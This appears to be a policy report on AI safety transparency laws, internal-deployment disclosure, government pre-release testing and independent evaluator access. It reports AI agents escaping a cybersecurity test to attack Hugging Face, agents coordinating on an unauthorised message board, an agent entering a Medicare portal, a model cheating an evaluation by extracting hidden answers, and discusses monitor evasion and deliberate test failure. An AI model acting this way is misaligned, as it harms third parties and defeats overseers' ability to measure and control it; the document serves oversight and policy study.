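Until recently, developers' commitments to publish safety test results were voluntary. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results whenever they release a new frontier model. They must also state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can publish this information in a system card. New York and the European Union have similar rules.

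| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Largely the same companies | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework and similar reports | Under the code, summaries of the framework and model reports where these help to assess or reduce risk |
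| What the authority gets in confidence | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Quarterly summaries of the same kind | The full framework and a full report on each model |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
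| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

Illinois' SB 315 also calls for independent audits.

SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it has published but does not prescribe any particular test. The company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then explain what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Outsiders can therefore tell that something is missing, and an investigator can later ask to see it.

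The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though a company has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This ban could matter more than the duty to publish. A company that wrote "we found no dangerous capability" after a careless test would have to explain why it thought the statement was reasonable.

SB 53 may partly work against its purpose, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to change "will" to "may". Stelling and colleagues had already found frameworks that grew weaker from one version to the next without a clear justification. SB 53 also discourages such weakening somewhat, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, though no official has to approve those reasons.

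Under the European rules, the regulator gets more information than in America, but the public gets less. Companies that sign the code of practice send the AI Office a full report on each model and publish a summary at most. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. The potential fines are also much larger than in America. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to 3 percent of it, or $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

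### Models that stay inside the company

Both state laws tie the public report to a model's release. A developer can therefore use a powerful new model internally for months, perhaps to write code and help train its successor, before it has to publish anything about that model. Developers send their regular summaries of the risks from internal use to state officials confidentially.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that existing rules leave open what companies should disclose about internal deployments. Their proposal covers any model that performs "privileged tasks", meaning work that materially shapes the company's AI research, development or infrastructure, such as generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining the systems on which training runs. Other researchers have counted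 only models that nobody outside the company can use. Under the broader definition, a company would still have to report on a model's internal work if it also sold the model to customers.

The proposal contains a long list of questions about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. The researchers would put four of them first, because they think the answers would tell outsiders a lot at little cost to the company:

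- What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees any?
- How do its internal models differ in capability from the ones the public can use?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

A company would answer the last question with a percentage. If the answer fell from 90 percent one year to 30 percent the next, outsiders would know that people were checking much less of the work that produces its future models, whatever the company said about its commitment to oversight.

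Charnock and colleagues want companies to report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. The public would get a general summary, while regulators and trusted outside testers would get the sensitive details. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce, but a model's role can change a lot in 90 days. Requiring a report after each significant change addresses that problem, but relies on the company to notice the change and decide that it is significant. Frequent changes might also lead to rushed reports.

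The researchers concede that nobody can fully verify such reports without access to the models and the systems around them. They still think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could count against them later. That seems optimistic, because a record deters a company only if someone is likely to discover the truth, and outsiders see less of a company's internal use of its models than of its other work.

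Some companies already disclose part of this. Anthropic reported that it set aside 24 hours for alignment stress tests before making its Claude Mythos Preview model widely available to staff. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card has a section on internal deployment, and in November 2026 the company wrote that it now monitors all internal deployments in which a model uses tools. That partly answers the question about safeguards, though a reader would also want to know how often the monitors miss something.

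### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI extended its monitoring after its agents (AI models that carry out tasks with tools) broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. These dates come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident and from press coverage.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 0 to 2 |
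| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | 9 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training | 38 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports | 46 |

The victim told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI needed better monitoring to close that gap, because reporting deadlines start only when a developer discovers an incident. The detailed reports came out 37 days after OpenAI made the connection, which is not unreasonable for a technical investigation but is a long wait for other companies that might have had the same weakness.

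News reports differed on how much work OpenAI had paused. It paused "some model development" according to *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, an agency report in The Straits Times, and "much of its model development" according to CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. The pause applied to training aimed at deployment, but without a fuller public account, readers could not tell how much of the company's work that was. Alabama opened an investigation into the breach in late August.

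SB 53 was already in force. If the breach was a "critical safety incident" and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the company had until 4 August to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
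- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents for a time, but no one is known to have been hurt. The attack also seems to have fallen far short of the law's threshold for a catastrophe. Only the provision on deception could plausibly apply. METR found in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, not whether they would deceive it.

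A lawyer for OpenAI could answer that exploiting a security hole is not deception, and that the breach did not show a higher risk of mass casualties. Both readings are defensible, so it is unclear whether California law required a report. The public cannot easily find out whether OpenAI made one, because the state keeps individual reports confidential. From 2027, the state must publish an annual summary of the reports with identifying details removed.

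New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. Its 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July, but its approach to incidents is similar enough to California's to raise the same doubt. Signatories to the stricter European code commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if nobody was injured. OpenAI has signed the code, so its deadline was 25 July if the code covered this incident, though it might have argued that the code did not apply to a test of models in its own laboratory. In any case, the European Commission could not fine OpenAI until 2 August, when its powers to do so began.

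### The Australian Medicare portal

In the other case, an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, 72 to 101 days later, depending on the date of access.

Legal deadlines run from the date the developer discovered the access. If its staff knew in June, they waited longer to report it than any of the three sets of rules allows for a reportable incident. If they found out in early September, while searching old records after the Hugging Face breach, they told the government promptly but had failed to notice the access for months. A regulator would need the discovery date to tell late reporting from late detection, and would have it if a rule required companies to state the dates of the event, the discovery and each notification.

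Even with that date, the state laws would probably not have required a report. Access to a portal does not meet their criteria of death, injury or a billion dollars in damage, and there is no public sign that the agent deceived its developer. Neither law treats a loss of privacy as a critical safety incident, although a health portal may hold sensitive information about many people.

The laws also send reports to the wrong place for a case like this. A report to California's emergency office or New York's regulator would not by itself have alerted the Australian government or Hugging Face, although they needed to close the security hole and check what the agents had seen. A duty to report any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, and to warn that organisation at once, would have covered both incidents. It would also produce many reports of trivial cases, so legislators would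 have to decide how serious an intrusion must be before the duty applies.

### What companies have reason to withhold

As with confidentiality agreements, the strongest argument for secrecy is that details of tests and safeguards could help someone do harm. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model might use information about safeguards to evade them. They say it is usually safe for a company to describe the training methods that shape a model's behaviour, but often unsafe to describe the monitors that catch violations.

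Another drawback of publishing test questions is that later models may learn the answers from the internet, so the test would no longer measure their ability. They may also learn what tests look like, which would worsen the problem cheema describes.

Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason for withholding information, but it has some merit. Competitors can learn about a company's plans from the share of computing power it gives to internal models, and might even speed up their own work in response. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing rounded or delayed figures and giving exact ones to regulators. Companies also fear embarrassment, but this is the hardest reason to justify because the public has the most reason to want evidence of weak safeguards. Mandatory publication could backfire, though, if companies stopped looking for problems they would have to disclose.

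Testers with confidential access can find faults that a published summary would never expose. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not need to publish how those systems work for him to do this. But cheema and Mowshowitz based their criticisms of the Mythos 5.2 card on what Anthropic had published. A regulator who received the same figures confidentially might have missed the same points, or noticed them and said nothing.

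Much of the information that outsiders lack about safety tests would not help an attacker. A company could publish when each test began and ended, which version of the model it tested, how much time outside testers had, who approved the release and whether anyone objected.

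## Government testing of models before release

Government testers can run their own tests rather than rely on what a developer publishes. They often test a version of the model that customers never get, and some testers have the security clearances required for work on weapons. But in both Britain and the United States, they need the developer's consent to test a model.

### How a test works

The developer and the government body first sign an agreement, usually a memorandum of understanding, which neither side can normally enforce in court. A typical test then has five steps:

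1. The developer gives the testers a nearly finished version of the model, usually over a remote connection, so that the weights stay on its own computers.
2. The testers run their tests until the release date approaches or they run out of money.
3. They compare the results with those of older models, and sometimes with those of human experts.
4. They report to the developer and may suggest improvements.
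5. The developer decides what to fix and when to release the model.

Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards for testing, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that includes CAISI. The ordinary version of a model refuses many requests for help with an attack, and testers who met only refusals would learn little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards. Testers can measure that ability with the safeguards off, but they also need the ordinary version to measure how easily an attacker could reach it.

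A short test can miss a real danger even if the testers make no mistakes. Suppose a model can carry out a cyberattack but succeeds in only one attempt out of twenty. Testers who have time for ten attempts have a 40 percent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. With time for sixty attempts, the chance rises to 95 percent.

Testing agents is harder than testing chatbots because an agent can reach the right result in a dangerous way. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of an agent booking a flight. Older tests check only whether the agent booked the right flight. To find any serious mistakes it made along the way, testers have to read the record of every step. Kapoor says there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

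Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can veto a release. In August 2024, Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI whether the American institute could delay or halt a model's release. Three weeks later, the institute announced its agreement with OpenAI and promised only feedback on "potential safety improvements".

### Promises around the Bletchley summit

Britain sought early access before the United States did. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes. That November he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where a group of governments and AI companies backed a legally non-binding plan for governments to help test new models before and after release.

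In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not given the British institute access to their newest models before release. The exception was Google DeepMind, which had allowed some access. An Anthropic co-founder told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice.

The companies had not publicly agreed to submit every model or to wait for the results, so releasing a model without showing it to British researchers did not necessarily break a promise. A company could give "early or priority access" by letting the researchers study one model but not the next. But Sunak's government had presented the Bletchley plan as a change from a system in which companies tested their own models, and people who heard that would reasonably have expected more.

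British testers had disclosed little about their early access to models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published that May, announced the institute's first technical results, which came from tests in April of publicly available models. The tests covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and a model's ability to act on its own. The institute could also have tested unreleased models in confidence.

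Government access to unreleased models soon improved. In June 2024 Anthropic said it had given UK AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before release, and that UK AISI had shared its results with the US AI Safety Institute.

### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) announced its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each agreement set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute also planned to research how to measure and reduce risks with the companies, and to give them feedback jointly with the UK AI Safety Institute.

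The announcement was more definite than the Bletchley plan because it named two companies and covered the period before release. But it did not specify what counted as a major new model, how many days the testers would get, or what would happen if they found something alarming.

NIST said the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic built on the 2023 voluntary commitments and President Biden's executive order. The agreements continued after President Trump revoked the order. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST disclosed that CAISI had renegotiated the earlier ones to fit instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. The announcements do not include the agreements' texts, so readers cannot tell from them what OpenAI and Anthropic gained or lost in the renegotiation. Neither announcement mentions Meta.

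The purpose also changed. In 2024 the institute wrote of safety research across a range of risks. CAISI now emphasises national security, and wants the government to understand "the state of international AI competition" as well as the abilities of particular models. Its agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. This gives CAISI access to people who know about weapons and secret hacking methods, but it also means more of the results are likely to stay secret.

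### What the public has seen of the tests

In May 2026, NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The announcement described both pre-release tests and "post-deployment assessment", so the total may include tests of models that customers were already using. CAISI has published reports on Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, which it could test without permission because their weights were public.

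Detailed public reports on tests of American models before release are much rarer. The clearest examples cover two joint tests by the American and British institutes in late 2024, one of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other of o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering. A February 2025 copy of the UK AI Security Institute's website lists both.

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarizes the second test, which US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also describe in a technical report. The institutes examined o1's ability in hacking, biology, and software and AI development. Each ran its own tests and compared o1 with earlier models. For tasks with many steps, the testers connected the model to software that let it use tools and try again when something failed. This matters because a model with poor tools may look less capable than it is.

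o1 solved 45 percent of the 40 public hacking exercises that the American institute gave it, while the best earlier model solved 35 percent. The difference was largely in cryptography, where o1 solved three problems that none of the earlier models had. In most of the other tests, it performed about as well as the best earlier models or somewhat worse.

The gap of ten percentage points amounts to 18 exercises against 14, so a few lucky attempts could account for much of it. The institutes warned that their time and resources were limited and that further testing might have found more. Their report is best read as a lower bound on o1's abilities, since failure under those conditions did not show that the model lacked an ability.

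OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published these findings in a report later that month. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentioned that both institutes had tested "a version of the o1 model" but did not include their results. Readers could not tell how much that version differed from the released model, or whether OpenAI had changed anything because of the tests.

Even so, the o1 report gave outsiders more information than a line in a system card saying that a government had tested the model. It included the number of exercises, the score and the comparison, which outsiders could examine and dispute. According to the Associated Press, members of Congress asked in August 2026 why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

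### The executive order of June 2026

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a separate route for government testing. The White House's text does not number the order, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies it as Executive Order 14409.

The section applies to a "covered frontier model", a label that depends only on how good the model is at cyber operations. The order would therefore not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, using a classified test and threshold.

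Three departments share the work: the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) through the NSA, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They need only consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, and CAISI does not appear in the text. A month earlier, CAISI had called itself industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI.

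Under the order, these agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. It was to let a company do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the partners that will get early access.

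Under the order, the 30 days of government access come before a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as coming before public release. Trusted partners are organisations that get a powerful model early, for instance so that they can find and repair flaws in their own systems before criminals can use the model. If a company plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and sell it to everyone from 1 May, the government's access could start on 30 January. That is 91 days before the public's access, although the order provides for only the first 30 of those days. It is unclear from the text when the 30 days end if a company has no trusted partners and sells straight to the public.

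The order sets only a maximum period of access, so a company that gave the NSA two days would still be within the limit, though the testers might learn very little. The order allows the company to ask for protection of its secrets, but does not require the agencies to publish their findings or to explain what they will do if a model fails.

The administration revised the scheme several times before settling on this version. An early draft would have made it mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump postponed a signing planned for 21 May because he did not want to risk the United States' lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. The draft he rejected in May allowed 90 days of access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to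 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR also found that Commerce's consulting role was new in the signed version.

The table compares the order with the earlier arrangements.

| | Bletchley plan, 2023 | Agreements of August 2024 | Agreements of May 2026 | Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Several leading companies | OpenAI and Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Any developer that chooses to take part |
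| Models | New frontier models, loosely defined | "Major new models" | Models not yet public, and some after release | Those above a classified threshold for cyber ability |
| Time before release | Not fixed | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Main tester | National institutes | US AI Safety Institute, working with UK AISI | CAISI, with other agencies | NSA and partner agencies |
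| Power to stop a release | None | None announced | None announced | None |

Unlike Biden's order, which rested on the Defense Production Act, Trump's invokes no particular statute, and its testing section instructs only officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray nevertheless sees "significant institutional architecture" in the order because it creates a classified test and a government-managed review period (*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). A later president or Congress could make the test and review compulsory more easily than create them from scratch. One bill in Congress proposes 45 days of access.

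### The unpublished framework

The agencies' deadline was 1 August 2026. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details of its contents. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would begin to use it.

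*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes voluntary tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. Talks on the next steps were still going on in early August, so testing may not have begun even though the document setting out the tests was finished.

The administration kept the framework secret through the autumn. It had not released the document in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. By early December, there was no sign that the framework had been published.

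Conner's last question matters for UK AISI. British testers have worked alongside American ones since 2024, and Anthropic still gave them a model to test in November 2026. If the framework restricted such sharing, a developer might have to choose between satisfying the US government and letting the better-funded UK institute look for problems.

### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration restricted two models without using that order. The Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models worldwide, including for Americans, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), a press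 release that drew on earlier reports.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the dispute in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws. The company called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

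The problem could have been dangerous even if it was as narrow as Anthropic believes, because one reliable way past the safeguards might be enough if the model is very good at finding flaws. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether it reacted to a serious threat or overreacted to a minor one.

The directive's legal basis is only partly known because the government never published the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) relies on Anthropic's account, which says the government cited "national security authorities". The most likely statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its regulations let the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an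 export.

It is less clear that a customer who uses a model over the internet receives an export. She sees the model's answers, but the weights stay with the developer. The department has previously treated access to cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. A court might have had to decide whether the same reasoning applied to Fable 5, but the department withdrew the directive after 18 days, on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive* (2026).

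OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration, according to MeriTalk's summary of a letter from five Democratic senators. Axios reported that the wide release followed negotiations. No known order, statute or directive required OpenAI to go slowly, and it may have had safety reasons of its own for doing so.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Issued an export control directive | Held discussions with OpenAI |
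| What the company did | Shut off both models worldwide | Limited public access, then announced a wide release |
| Known legal basis | Export controls, with the exact provision undisclosed | None |
| What the government has published about its reasons | Nothing detailed | Nothing detailed |

The directive did not contradict the June order, which rules out compulsory licensing only under its own section on testing; the administration used a different power. This distinction may not matter much to a developer, though. It can refuse to show the NSA a model in January, but the Commerce Department could restrict the same model in March without publicly explaining why. A company that expects hundreds of millions of dollars from a release might well prefer a month of testing to that risk.

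Developers that cooperate with the government still face this risk. Anthropic had been in a testing agreement for almost two years when it received the directive. The agreement let the government examine models but did not commit it to raise its objections before release or to accept the company's fixes.

TechTarget warns that taking part in government testing may become an unofficial requirement for companies with federal contracts.

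### The senators' letters and the administration's replies

On 3 August 2026, Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to senior officials to ask what the government had demanded of OpenAI and Anthropic. They requested an unclassified account, within 30 days, of the policy on limiting access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary. Warner had also signed a 2024 letter from senators seeking explanations from OpenAI.

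They complained mainly that the administration's approach was unpredictable. They called it "ad hoc" and argued that foreign governments and companies might turn to Chinese models if they thought Washington could suddenly cut off American ones. MeriTalk reports that they wanted Congress to set the rules by statute. Anthropic took a similar position. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

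In October two Democratic senators sent another letter, this time about the industry's influence over the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The same administration can be accused of both bullying AI companies and deferring to them, because secret negotiations allow both. The order told agencies to design the framework with developers, and officials discussed the result with industry while the public could not read it. In private, officials could give easy terms to a well-connected company and harsh ones to a company in dispute with the administration.

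The choice of trusted partners creates a similar opening. The order contains no criteria for choosing them, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes. A bank or hospital that gets a powerful model early can repair its systems before its competitors can. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued.

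Another objection is that the NSA's director helps to set the threshold and then decides which models cross it. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, argues that nobody outside this process can catch its mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and do not rely on AI companies for money. However, they depend on the Defense Department, so they would find it harder to contradict the NSA than to resist a developer. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

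The administration has defended the order mainly against the charge that it regulates too much. Its spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security", according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The 30-day limit and the ban on compulsory licensing support her claim that the order is a compromise, but they don't address the senators' complaint about restrictions the administration imposed by other means.

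The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret. A developer who knew them could train a model to fail them on purpose and stay below the threshold, and a hostile government might learn which kinds of attack American agencies fear most. But the administration could keep the questions secret and still publish how long a review takes, who decides and whether a company can appeal.

### A testing body without a statute

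The Commerce Department set up CAISI after Biden's 2023 order. Congress never passed a law creating it, so the administration can change its name and priorities without a vote. The administration recently renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

CAISI's leadership has been just as unsettled. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of getting it, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. CAISI's annual allocation is $10 million, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. UK AISI has more money and staff, but it also has no statutory power to demand models.

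Two former officials told the news agency in November that the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but as long as CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether someone has changed a finding.

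It is also unclear what the government wants its own testers to do. The accord that six companies signed with Trump in September relies on internal controls, outside auditors and third-party evaluations, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a move in the opposite direction from the June order. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what role remains for government testing if companies hire their own evaluators. A company can dismiss an evaluator it pays but cannot dismiss CAISI, although it can still refuse to give CAISI a model.

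The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can buy access to a model that is already on the market, but to test one before release, it has to ask the company that built it. By contrast, Congress has authorized the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to crash-test vehicles, publish the data and set standards that manufacturers must meet. The agency can buy the cars it tests from dealers.

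## Access for independent testers and auditors

Like CAISI, independent testers need a developer's consent, but they have no government backing if the developer refuses. Most are small nonprofits, such as METR and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model is deceiving its developer. They can study only what the company shows them and publish only what their contract allows, so anyone relying on their findings needs to know those terms.

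### What each kind of access can reveal

| What the tester gets | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | How the released product responds, safeguards included | What the model could do without safeguards |
| A model without safeguards | Which dangerous tasks the model can perform | Why it acts as it does, and how the company uses it |
| Records of the model's reasoning | Whether it planned to cheat or recognised a test | Anything that influenced the model but that it did not write down |
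| Internal documents, systems and staff | What the company tested, what it skipped and whether its monitoring works | Whatever the company still withholds |

Independent testers need a model without safeguards for the same reason as government testers: refusals through the public interface reveal little about its abilities.

Many models reason in writing before they answer, but customers often see only a summary of this text. The raw version can explain otherwise ambiguous behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the reasoning of the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face and concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. A log of the agents' actions might have fitted either explanation.

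Documents and interviews can show what a company chose not to test. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, it used existing internal papers, written answers and interviews with key employees. Interviews help because testers who rely on documents alone have to know which ones to request, and employees can point out gaps that outsiders had not thought of. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that staff "tell you what you're missing".

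Deeper access often comes with tighter limits on publication. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to attack its internal monitoring system. They could read internal code and talk to some technical staff, but they had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and the testers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

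### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. It worked under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR did not say how many days it had for the evaluation.

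METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depends heavily on how one counts such attempts.

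| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model would not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based that judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

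METR focused on what the model could do, not on whether it had aims its developer did not intend. METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected similar misbehaviour and shared what it found. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it. To find out, testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation does not give them.

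OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review only for secrets, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could have abandoned that understanding without breaking the contract, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

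Testers also have limited time. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, METR (2026) had remote access for ten business days and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, which it published in its system card. METR asked whether AI had dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic, but said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic nevertheless wrote in the card that external testing was consistent with its finding of no sustained doubling in pace. That statement may be accurate, but a hasty reader could mistake the testing for a compliance check.

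METR does not accept payment for this work, though companies give it access and tokens (free use of their models), according to its *Featured Research*. It still depends on companies to invite it back, and a developer that dislikes a finding can leave it out of testing for the next release. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with companies had affected its judgement. For example, it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and offered participating companies a "silent exit option".

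### Six days at OpenAI

METR got more access when it investigated the Hugging Face breach. Two of its employees and a researcher from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July. The investigators did not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or how OpenAI had investigated the attack and planned to prevent another.

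The original plan was a single two-day visit. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 records of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They reported that this selection left gaps, and OpenAI invited them back to study 1,196 records, including some they had already seen. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have seen only about a fifth of the records they eventually reviewed.

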